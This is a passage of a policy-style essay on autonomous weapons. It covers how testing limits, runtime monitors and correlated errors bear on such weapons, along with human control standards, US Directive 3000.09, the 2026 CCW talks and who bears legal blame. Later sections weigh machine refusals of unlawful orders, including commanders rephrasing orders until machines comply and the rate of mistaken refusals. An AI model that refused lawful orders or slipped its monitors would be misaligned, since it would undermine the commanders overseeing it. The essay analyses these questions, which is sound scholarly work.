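None of these explanations seems to apply to a fixed rule, which needs no training. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes hand-written AI as "just software" from a tester's point of view. This is fair for a single program with known inputs, but several such programs can surprise the people who wrote them.

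Two systems can each follow their rules and still cause a problem that a test of either one alone would not reveal. Suppose a friendly drone protects aircraft by recording the enemy radar's pulses and sending them back as false echoes. A munition designed to home in on those pulses may steer towards the drone. Or suppose two hostile armies each program their patrols to keep one more drone in the air than the other side. The rule takes one line of code, and its effect is easy to predict against an enemy that keeps a fixed number in the air. When both armies use it, each launch triggers another until all their drones are in the air.

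The number of combinations grows too quickly for people to check them all. Ten systems with four operating modes each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, before counting the different orders in which events can occur. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that emergent behaviours of complex AI agents appear "only through interaction with the world and with other agents". Simple agents can also produce emergent behaviour, as the drone patrols show.

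An enemy can also exploit a predictable weapon. Someone who captures a radar-hunting munition can test it against thousands of signals to learn exactly what triggers it. The enemy can then surround a real radar with 20 cheap transmitters that send the same pulses. If the munition can't tell them apart, it has a 1 in 21 chance of choosing the radar. The enemy could also put a transmitter beside a school so that a strike there causes a scandal.

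Learned software is harder to understand by reading it, but this gives only limited protection. An enemy with a copy can use a program to search for inputs that fool the software, as researchers already do to design camouflage against vehicle detectors.

### What clean trials can establish

People can't predict everything a system will do by reading its rules or code, so they have to run it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, says testing should provide evidence of how equipment performs under "operationally-representative conditions". People can calculate how much evidence a given number of successful trials provides.

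If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, testers set this chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A system that really failed once in 1,000 trials would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is lower.

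| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

At ten live trials a day, 3,000 trials would take 300 days. Even 3,000 may be too few for a weapon that encounters many harmless objects. At the Patriot's 2003 rate of about one friendly shootdown in 20,500 flights, a test with 3,000 flights would have had an 86% chance of ending without a friendly shootdown.

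The trials must also be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the system fails, they have 30 independent trials instead of 3,000. If they see no failures, they can rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Repeating a test of a fixed rule with exactly the same readings adds almost no information. A system that remembers earlier runs changes slightly during the test. Richard and colleagues found that established test methods generally assume that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, an assumption that does not hold for such systems.

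The result holds only for conditions like those sampled. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors such as wind, sun angle, vegetation, bystanders and enemy action, and estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. If all 3,000 trials take place in clear weather but a tenth of real missions take place in fog, the trials support a failure rate below 0.1% only for clear weather. The rate across all missions could still be as high as about 10%, because the system might fail every time in fog.

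Scherer imagines such a case, in which an autonomous weapon is ordered to strike sniper nests in a city. The weapon has fought in several conflicts without incident, but never on the street where it now destroys a house and kills ten civilians. It targeted the house because similar houses had often held snipers in an earlier war. Soldiers who knew the area would have realised that glare from a glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper.

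Longer missions have a similar effect. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists a mission's duration and geographic extent among the things that can invalidate an earlier risk assessment. If 3,000 one-hour flights without a failure show a failure rate below 0.1% per hour, a six-hour flight could still have about a 0.6% chance of failure, and a larger area could include untested conditions.

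An enemy can deliberately choose conditions that make a system fail. If one signal in 10,000 makes a munition attack the wrong object, a test using 3,000 random signals has only a 26% chance of including it, but an enemy who finds that signal can send it every time. Testers therefore have to search for failures as well as measure how often they occur. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook recommends separate tests of average and worst-case performance for learned systems. Standard test designs measure a system at selected points and assume that its behavior changes smoothly between them. This works for aircraft because engineers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound. They have no comparable theory for predicting where a learned model will suddenly go wrong, so these designs tend to make the model look more predictable than it is.

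Random trials in realistic conditions can reveal failures that nobody had thought of, so *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) goes a little too far when it objects to relying on tests at all because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". But testers need to recognise a failure when they see one, which is difficult for systems that act on a purpose. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that reorders priorities between levels of command. It may be responding sensibly to new intelligence or misreading the commander's intent, and the output looks the same either way. Testers could rerun the scenario without the new intelligence. If the agent still changes the priorities, the intelligence was probably not the reason.

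Testers can also measure the wrong thing. The AI guidebook gives the example of a chemical-weapons detector whose contractor is rewarded for detecting as many attacks as possible. The detector may pass its test but give so many false alarms that it is useless on a mission. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank report on American defence testing, also warns that technical measures may not match operational performance.

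### Simulation and formal proof

Testers can run a million flights in a simulator for less than the cost of a few thousand real ones, and can automatically vary the weather, the sensors and the position of every object. If none of the million fails, that supports a failure rate below three in a million, but only inside the simulator. Testers would have simulated the glare in Scherer's example only if they already suspected that it mattered. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that live tests usually cover only a small part of the conditions people want to simulate, which makes the simulator hard to check. Learned software adds to the problem because it can be sensitive to details that a human, or the simulator's designer, would consider irrelevant.

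Analysis can find problems without trials. Before the flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team traced who or what controlled each part of the system and how each command could become dangerous. According to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, the team found 50 safety-critical issues that the mandatory safety reviews had missed, and these led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some of the issues were unclear handovers between the human and the software, which even thousands of flights without a handover would not have revealed.

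Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software has a certain property for every input in a defined range. It suits fixed limits well. Suppose a munition may strike only if it calculates that the target is at least 50 metres inside the permitted area. If its calculated position for the target is never wrong by more than 30 metres, any target it is allowed to strike must be inside the area. Engineers still have to prove that the code enforces the limit correctly. The result then holds for every flight in which the error stays within 30 metres, including flights nobody has tested. If an enemy shifts the munition's satellite navigation by 500 metres, the proof is still valid, but its assumption about the error is false and the munition could strike outside the permitted area.

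Large neural networks are much harder to verify. The AI guidebook cites a tool that in 2018 proved safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, and notes that language models are orders of magnitude larger. A plain-language goal such as "protect the corridor" is also too vague for a proof. Engineers can instead prove that a small, separate program will block any strike outside the area, whatever the large model outputs. Commanders can then predict that the munition won't strike outside the area, even if they can't predict what else it will do.

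### Monitoring and retesting

Other dangers are too complicated for a simple limit, so designers may add a monitor that checks the learned software during the mission, an arrangement called runtime assurance. The monitor tests, for example, whether the current situation was rare in training or whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output. If the results suggest the learned software is unreliable, the monitor switches to a simpler and more dependable program.

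Suppose the learned software makes a dangerous error in 1% of situations. The monitor catches 90% of these errors, and the simpler program handles 95% of the ones it catches. The remaining failure rate is

*0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.145%*.

This is much lower, but still above 1 in 1,000. The monitor will also interrupt the learned software when nothing is wrong, which may harm the mission. According to the AI guidebook, testers must check the monitor, the simpler program and the switch between them, and look for new problems that arise when they interact. The simpler program needs particular attention if it takes over during a sharp turn.

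Updates can make earlier tests obsolete. When engineers change a line in a fixed rule, they can often trace which behaviour it affects and retest only that behaviour. When they retrain a neural network to recognise tanks in snow, millions of its parameters may change, and it may get worse at recognising them on tarmac. Strictly speaking, the earlier 3,000 failure-free trials then apply to a different system. A developer who updated the network weekly and repeated the full test each time would need 156,000 trials a year.

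The American rules are less demanding. They come from the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons and are reproduced in its autonomy guidebook. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must check that further changes have not degraded critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. Any new operating state needs its own tests, as directed by the Pentagon's chief of operational testing. The military service that owns the weapon must also monitor the weapon's environment for changes that require more testing, even if the software stays the same. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational tests of both AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

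These rules may miss a system whose behavior changes without a software update. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and hands it from one watch to the next. It passes on its own guesses along with what the sensors detected, without marking which is which. Over time the guesses affect what it does, but nobody has altered the software, so nothing triggers a retest. They propose monitoring such systems in service and giving test results an expiry date. They base this on 240 test practices from public documents and have not tried it on a military system, but the reasoning applies to any machine with a lasting memory.

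### Human subordinates and identical copies

Human subordinates are unpredictable too. Mission command depends on officers doing things their superiors did not foresee, and the company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study matched their superior's intent only about a third of the time. No commander expects to predict a lieutenant's every movement, so it would be odd to demand this of a machine. Testing even favours the machine in one respect, because trials of one munition are evidence about every munition with the same software. Nobody can put a lieutenant through 3,000 trials, and even if they could, the results would be of little use in predicting what the next lieutenant will do.

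Neural networks and human officers make different kinds of mistakes. A commander can guess where a tired or frightened officer might go wrong, because the commander has been tired and frightened too. The commander would find it much harder to guess that changing a few pixels will make a network misclassify a bus as a missile launcher.

Two groups with the same error rate can differ in how many mistakes they make at once. If 100 officers each have a 1% chance of misreading an order and attacking the wrong target, and their mistakes are independent, then on average one of them will do so, and it is very unlikely that many will. If 100 munitions run the same software, receive the same readings and have a 1% chance of meeting a situation that this software gets wrong, then there is a 1% chance that all 100 will make the same mistake together.

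| | 100 independent officers | 100 identical munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrong attack | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |

The average number of mistakes is the same, and the munitions are much more likely to complete an operation without any. But if one munition makes a mistake, all 100 make it. One officer's mistake can warn the other 99, whereas the munitions may all strike before anyone has seen the first explosion. Along a ceasefire line, the enemy might accept that one strike was an accident but would probably assume that 100 simultaneous strikes were ordered.

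Real cases lie between these extremes. If any two of the n machines or people have a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the total number of errors is

*n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]*.

If 100 officers or munitions each have a 1% chance of error, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 1 if the errors are independent, 3.3 if the correlation between them is 0.1, and 10 if they are identical. Officers who share a doctrine, a rumour or a bad map don't make fully independent mistakes. Munitions flying over different villages receive different readings, so their errors need not be identical. A fixed rule can produce shared errors as easily as learned software can, since every Patriot battery with the same overly broad criteria would have misclassified the same flight path.

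If each machine learned separately, their errors would be less alike, but testing one would be less informative about the others. Machines that share a memory may have both problems, similar errors and less informative tests, because a single change could, as Richard and colleagues warn, shift the behaviour of the whole group at once.

A commander can reduce the danger by launching the munitions in stages. If five go first and somebody checks what they hit before the other 95 leave, a shared error that appears on the first flights causes five wrong strikes instead of 100. The check takes time and requires a way to see the targets, and it won't catch an error that begins only after the rest have launched.

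## Human control and responsibility

A commander who launches five of 100 munitions, checks what they hit and then launches the other 95 does not steer any of them. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether this gives people enough control over the use of force, and about who should be held responsible if the munitions hit the wrong targets. The answers depend partly on whether the munitions follow a fixed rule or act to achieve a given purpose.

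### Four standards

The United States asks whether the force used is the force that commanders and operators intended. Its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks distinguished this from "human control", a term it thought "risks obscuring the genuine challenges". It holds that people need to exercise an "appropriate" level of judgement over the use of force, and that the right level differs between weapons, operations and even functions of the same weapon. An operator can have control while exercising hardly any judgement, for example by approving every strike by reflex. The reverse is also possible, as when an officer studies an area for a week and then launches a munition that nobody can recall.

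Both fixed rules and purposes can meet this standard, as long as the results match the intention. Its weakness is that a commander can meet it by intending a wider range of results. If the order is to kill everything in a field, as Kokhanovskyy described the test near Bakhmut, hardly any strike in that field can be unintended. The law of war still protects civilians and the wounded there, but that protection doesn't come from the standard. The word "appropriate" doesn't set a minimum either.

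Meaningful human control requires people to understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to direct its use of force. Its supporters define it differently. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives one of the more exact definitions, which has two conditions. The system must respond to people's reasons for and against an action, which they call tracking. People must also be able to trace its behaviour to at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral responsibility for it.

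Neither fixing decisions in advance nor working from a purpose meets both the tracing and tracking conditions by itself. A Harpy does well on tracing but badly on tracking, because it can't respond to a reason not to attack a radar, such as a ceasefire. A munition that works from a purpose might respond to more of the commander's reasons, but fewer people understand it, so it does worse on tracing.

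Hepworth and colleagues object that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and a "micro-management approach", and so limits what armed forces can do with better machines. The objection is fair against versions that require a person to approve every shot, but it has less force against those that let people exercise control beforehand, through limits on area, time and targets.

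Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with meaningful human command, under which people set the intent and the bounds, and the machine decides how to carry out the intent within those bounds. They draw on Australian military doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and exercises them by making decisions and leading. Control is narrower because it covers authority over only part of what a subordinate organisation does.

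Command suits a machine that works from a purpose, and armies already command their officers this way. But a lieutenant who accepts an order becomes accountable for how she carries it out, while her commander remains accountable for giving it. A munition can't be accountable, so if the commander gives it the same order, only the commander is left to answer for the attack. Devitt's version of meaningful human command preserves more accountability, because it relies on advance directives that record who is responsible for which function.

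Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of the rest. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the call for a ban in arguing that learning systems can exploit opportunities their designers never foresaw.

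The ICRC's test concerns effects, so a system that follows a fixed rule can still fail it. A munition that searches for radars over villages for six hours responds predictably to each pulse, but nobody can predict who will be standing next to the radar. A learned system confined to an empty stretch of sea may have more predictable effects. This focus on effects is also the ICRC's best argument against the American standard, since commanders can't exercise much judgement about effects they can't foresee.

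The difficulty with the ban is the word "sufficiently". Nobody can predict exactly where every shell will land, so a ban would have to specify which effects people must be able to predict, and how well. In the air-corridor calculation, the goal-driven munition's individual moves were harder to foresee than those of the munition with fixed settings, but it was more likely to get the aircraft through unseen. The ICRC could answer that the calculation counted only successful flights and left out anyone the munition might have killed.

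| Standard | Fixed rule | Goal, purpose or examples |
|---|---|---|
| American judgement standard | Acceptable if people understood where the rule would apply | Acceptable if the force used matches the intention |
| Meaningful human control | Easy to understand, but can't respond to most changes after launch | May respond to more changes, but is harder to understand |
| Meaningful human command | Carries out intent only where staff foresaw the situation | A natural fit, though the machine can't answer for its part |
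| ICRC ban on unpredictable weapons | Depends mostly on how well people know the area | Depends also on how well they know the machine |

### Directive 3000.09 in late 2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, puts the American standard into effect. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that the required human judgement means someone has to study the conditions on the ground and choose to use the weapon, which may then work by itself. The Directive doesn't require manual control or a "human in the loop", a person who approves each engagement. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

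Senior officials have to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a copy of the directive in a database of AI policies, a modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This rule works best for changes that engineers make, such as retraining a network. A commander who gives orders in plain language can assign a machine a new mission in one sentence without changing its software. To cover such orders, officials would have to approve a range of missions in advance, and somebody would have to notice when an order fell outside it.

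The exemption for supervised defensive weapons also covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, as long as those weapons target equipment and not people. When the current edition appeared in 2023, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this provision had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No revision had appeared publicly by early December, so the January 2023 edition on the Department of Defense's website is still the public policy, though the department could have issued new instructions internally.

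In a memorandum, the White House said the updated directive should lead to the "deliberate adoption" of AI that stays under the chain of command. It also complained that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with bureaucracy. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the department would reduce them if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described how a "relatively obscure" document had become central to an argument about military AI.

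Others want the directive to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, even if a separate drone delivers the explosive. This would close a gap in the review of language models that turn a commander's purpose into fixed settings at headquarters. Without this change, a reviewer of the munition would see only a familiar fixed rule and might never examine the software that produced it.

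Congress has asked for more information about how the department applies its policy. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes a law that covers the notification of waivers under the directive and adds provisions on legal reviews. A congressional watchdog found in October that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its own AI guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

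The next edition's requirements will soon apply to many more machines. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to reach initial capability by October 2027. Officials wrote that the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

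### The experts' text

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts worked on a draft, the rolling text, from 2024 to 2026. Under the December version of the *Rolling Text* (2025), states must not use these weapons against civilians or acquire any that can't comply with the law of war. Much of this restates existing law.

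The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer, and "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate". Hepworth and colleagues see the phrase as a move away from meaningful human control.

The position of the phrase in the draft also matters. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, written by a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes how the chair moved it from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. A government could easily argue that the phrase adds nothing new when it appears under existing law, but among the specific obligations it looks more like an additional duty. Türkiye's delegation resisted that reading, stating for the record in a United Nations transcript that references to control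 and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon.

The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, whether their targeting decisions are fixed in advance or extrapolated. It therefore includes both a Harpy with a library of radar pulses and a drone with a learned target category. In a working paper on the July 2026 version, the ICRC (2026) called this description "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it.

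It is sensible for a definition of autonomy to cover both fixed rules and purposes that a machine must interpret. Britain's former doctrine instead defined autonomy by what a machine understands, and no existing weapon met that definition. But the duties that follow from a definition could still differ between the two approaches, because people need to check different things before launch. For a fixed rule, they mainly need to know what is in the area. For a purpose, they also need evidence of how the machine interprets it, and a general reference to judgement and control leaves open how much evidence is enough.

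Castellanos-Jankiewicz identifies two other gaps in the experts' final report. The report covers human control before and during deployment, but once the enemy jams a drone, only what people did before launch can matter for liability. It also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Governments then had to decide at the treaty's review conference in November whether to negotiate binding rules.

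A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though the legal news service Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

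*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened over the final night. The "protocol" first became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

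The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

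Under the earlier mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the experts were to consider and formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The new mandate is for the instrument itself, which is some progress, but the states that opposed a treaty mandate in November can still block a binding text in 2028. For at least the next two years, national policies and the existing law of war will determine what commanders may delegate.

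### Three arguments about blame

The experts' draft included the principle that people can't transfer responsibility and accountability to machines. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and added that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. A treaty can name a responsible person, but blaming that person may still be unfair if they could not have prevented the strike.

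The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon it would be unfair to blame anyone. He imagined an aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. His argument has five steps:

1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not fairly to blame, because the weapon makes choices that they could not predict or control.
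3. The commander is not fairly to blame, because the order did not determine whom the weapon attacked.
4. The machine is not to blame, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody else is left to blame, so armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument does not apply to a fixed rule, and he did not intend it to. The Patriot's misidentification of the Tornado followed predictably from its criteria, so there are people to blame for the shootdown, although it may be hard to divide the blame among them.

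If a munition selects targets based on a purpose, its programmers and commander may be unable to predict which object it will attack, but they may still know roughly how often it attacks the wrong one. People who knowingly take an unreasonable risk are to blame for the harm even if they couldn't foresee the details. A driver who speeds past a school, for example, is to blame whichever child the car hits. If nobody has any idea how large the risk is, launching the munition over a town is reckless.

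In the remaining case, everybody tested carefully, the risk was small and reasonable, and the munition still hit a clinic. Perhaps nobody is to blame. The same can be true when a fin breaks on a well-made bomb, and few people conclude that using bombs is always unjust. Sparrow's first step therefore seems too strong. He could reply that the munition selected the clinic, which a broken fin doesn't do, and that whoever made the choice owes the families of the dead an answer. That reply is persuasive only if the munition's selection was a choice in the moral sense.

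Michael Robillard denied that it could be a choice without an owner. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), he argued that Sparrow's weapon is an incoherent idea, because it makes real decisions but isn't responsible for them. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A weapon either makes genuine decisions or it does not.
2. If it does, it is an agent and can be responsible for them.
3. If it does not, its "choices" merely carry out decisions that people made earlier, when they designed, programmed and deployed it.
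4. Either way, no genuine decision lacks someone responsible for it.

The third step describes a fixed rule well. People chose the pulse pattern and drew the search area, and the strike follows from those choices. Even with a fixed rule, though, the munition may strike something they did not decide to attack. If the staff who set it to attack the radar had decided to attack one on a hillside, and it strikes one beside a hospital, it would be misleading to say that the munition carried out their decision.

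The gap is wider for a learned category. Nobody may have decided whether a farm tractor with steel plates was a target. People decided to train a network on certain pictures and to launch it over farmland. They are responsible for those decisions, but neither was a decision to strike the tractor. The second step is also doubtful. A four-year-old and a dog both make decisions, but people don't hold either responsible as they would an adult. The same might be true of a machine, which is close to Sparrow's view.

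In *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, published in the International Review of the Red Cross, the lawyer Tim McFarland argued that a machine's autonomy changes its relationship with people without making it independent of them. A weapon's software determines how it behaves, and developers produce that software. When operators stop directing a weapon, control over its behaviour therefore passes to the developers.

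The Patriot case supports his view, since the crew had about a minute to decide, while the people who wrote the missile criteria had years. Control of a Harpy is divided, because the commander still approves where and when it is used.

McFarland's argument needs a qualification for machines that extrapolate. Developers shape a learned policy through its reward and training, but they may not know what it will do in a village, so they influence its behaviour without directing it. Orders in plain language also return some control to the commander. If a commander tells an agent to clear a district and its training leads it to interpret this as an order to attack everyone there, an investigator would need a record of both the order and the interpretation. The investigator would also have to rerun the system with other wordings to see how much the commander's wording and the training each contributed.

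### Precaution and criminal intent

Legal duties apply even though philosophers disagree about blame. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC lists the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states.

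With a fixed rule, people must verify the target before launch. They can verify that a pulse pattern belongs to an enemy radar and that the map shows no hospital nearby. If a hospital opens there an hour later, its presence will not "become apparent" to anyone, because the munition cannot detect it and nobody is watching. Nobody can intervene once a munition without a link is in the air, so a commander could argue that further checks were not feasible. Whether they were feasible depends on whether the question is asked about the time after launch or before it, when the commander could have chosen a shorter window, a smaller area or a weapon with a camera and a radio.

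A munition that works from a purpose might detect the hospital and hold off. This could help the commander comply with the law, but the duty belongs to people, and they can't meet it by assuming that the machine will detect the hospital. They need evidence that it usually detects such sites. Developers have most of that evidence, yet Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide on an attack, and an engineer who trained a network three years before the war may have done neither. If McFarland is right that control shifts towards developers, the duty of precaution doesn't fully shift with it.

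Criminal law is harder to apply, because it usually requires a guilty mind. Under Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a person must normally mean to cause a result or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have read this awareness as virtual certainty that the result will occur, so carelessness is not enough.

The earlier example of a recogniser over a district with 1,000 civilian vehicles shows how this could work. If the false-match rate is 0.1% and errors are independent, the chance that the weapon attacks at least one civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, which is a serious risk but not a virtual certainty. Over ten such missions, the chance rises above 99.99%. A commander who knows the test results would then know that the weapon will hit some civilian vehicle, though not which one or when. A prosecutor would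 still have to prove a particular crime, such as launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, and each mission taken alone might not meet that definition.

The knowledge requirement also gives commanders a reason not to ask for the test results. A rule requiring them to read the results before launch would remove that excuse.

Fixed settings can make intent easier to prove, because they record what people chose. Writing about the Zaporizhzhia attack, Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths when the operators had selected only a category of target. But if operators deliberately programmed a drone to attack a civilian petrol station, a prosecutor wouldn't need to show that they had chosen the victims, since intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime. His point is stronger when people give the weapon a purpose instead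 of fixed settings. If a munition ordered only to "protect the corridor" strikes a school, nobody meant to attack the school, and the order is evidence of a lawful intention.

Lawyers sometimes turn to command responsibility, under which superiors answer for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. It fits poorly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a munition can't commit one. State responsibility is more promising, because a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation whether or not a court can convict an individual. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty to build on this with enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that make them. Such rules would not punish individuals criminally, but they would give the people who decide what to buy and build a reason to care about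 the error rate.

### Soldiers who refuse

Human soldiers can be blamed for a crime afterwards, and they sometimes prevent one by refusing to take part. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in October 2026 that soldiers' independent judgement guards against unlawful orders and that machines could remove this check.

The law relies on the same check. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a soldier can't use a superior's order as a defence if the order was manifestly unlawful. In practice the check is unreliable. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, although a few refused to shoot and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing civilians. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup,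 and the coup collapsed.

Soldiers' refusal can prevent large crimes partly because such crimes need many people. Suppose an unlawful operation needs at least 80 of 100 soldiers to obey, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing. The operation then has less than a 2% chance of going ahead. If 100 machines run the same software, and that software has a 30% chance of refusing the order, there is a 70% chance that all of them obey. The real difference is smaller because soldiers in one unit influence each other. However, a commander can also test the machines in private beforehand and rephrase the order until they comply, whereas soldiers who hear an unlawful order in a rehearsal may report it.

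A weapon that follows a fixed rule can't refuse an unlawful order, so any check has to come from the staff who enter its settings and the crew who launch it. There may be only a handful of these people, even for an attack with hundreds of munitions. But they still have to specify the unlawful attack as an area and a target profile, so they know what they are doing.

A language model that extrapolates from its orders can in principle recognise that one is criminal, which a Harpy can't, but it can also serve a criminal purpose that nobody has spelled out. A commander might say that he never wants trouble from a certain village again, and a system built to infer his intent could infer a criminal order that he was careful not to state. Copying his judgement more closely would also leave the system with less independent judgement of its own.

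### What a machine should refuse

A built-in refusal resembles a delegation limit, except that the commander who gives the order can't lift it. There is a strong case for building some refusals into machines that interpret intent, because those machines replace subordinates who would have had to decide whether to obey. But a machine often lacks the information to judge an order. Whether a strike on a hospital is lawful, for example, can depend on whether the enemy is using the building to fight, whether warnings were given, and intelligence the machine hasn't seen. A commander can also lie to the machine about all of these, or divide a crime into tasks that each look harmless.

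Mistaken refusals would also be common. Suppose 5 in 1,000 strike orders are unlawful, and a machine refuses 80% of those and 2% of the lawful ones. It refuses 4 unlawful orders and about 20 lawful ones, so roughly five in six refusals are mistaken. Commanders would soon demand an override, and if they controlled it, they could also use it to force through unlawful orders.

Requiring a machine to always refuse a short list of orders is easier to defend than giving it a general power to judge legality. The list could include orders to leave no survivors or to execute prisoners without trial, since no further facts would make those lawful. Orders to attack civilians are harder to put on the list, because civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. If an order is doubtful and there is time, the machine could hold and refer the question to a legal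 adviser outside the commander's direct control. A ship's crew may die if its gun waits for legal advice while a missile approaches, so weapons limited to shooting down missiles need different rules from those that target people.

Commanders can't write the list, because it exists to restrain them. Companies know the software best, but they are unelected, and a company that could switch off an army's weapons would have great power over the government. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires that no company be able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires AI systems to comply with the law. A refusal could satisfy both requirements if the government knew about it and had approved it, but not if a company could switch it on from outside.

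This leaves the government, which may be the source of the unlawful order. A legislature could set the list by law, and courts or inspectors could check that the software in service matches it. Who can change the list matters as much as what is on it, because engineers who can train a refusal into a model can usually train it out. If a defence minister can order such a change in secret, the list restrains junior officers but not the minister. Requiring a second signature from someone the minister can't dismiss would restore part of the check that reluctant soldiers provide, though it would depend on one person's willingness to refuse instead of that of many soldiers.
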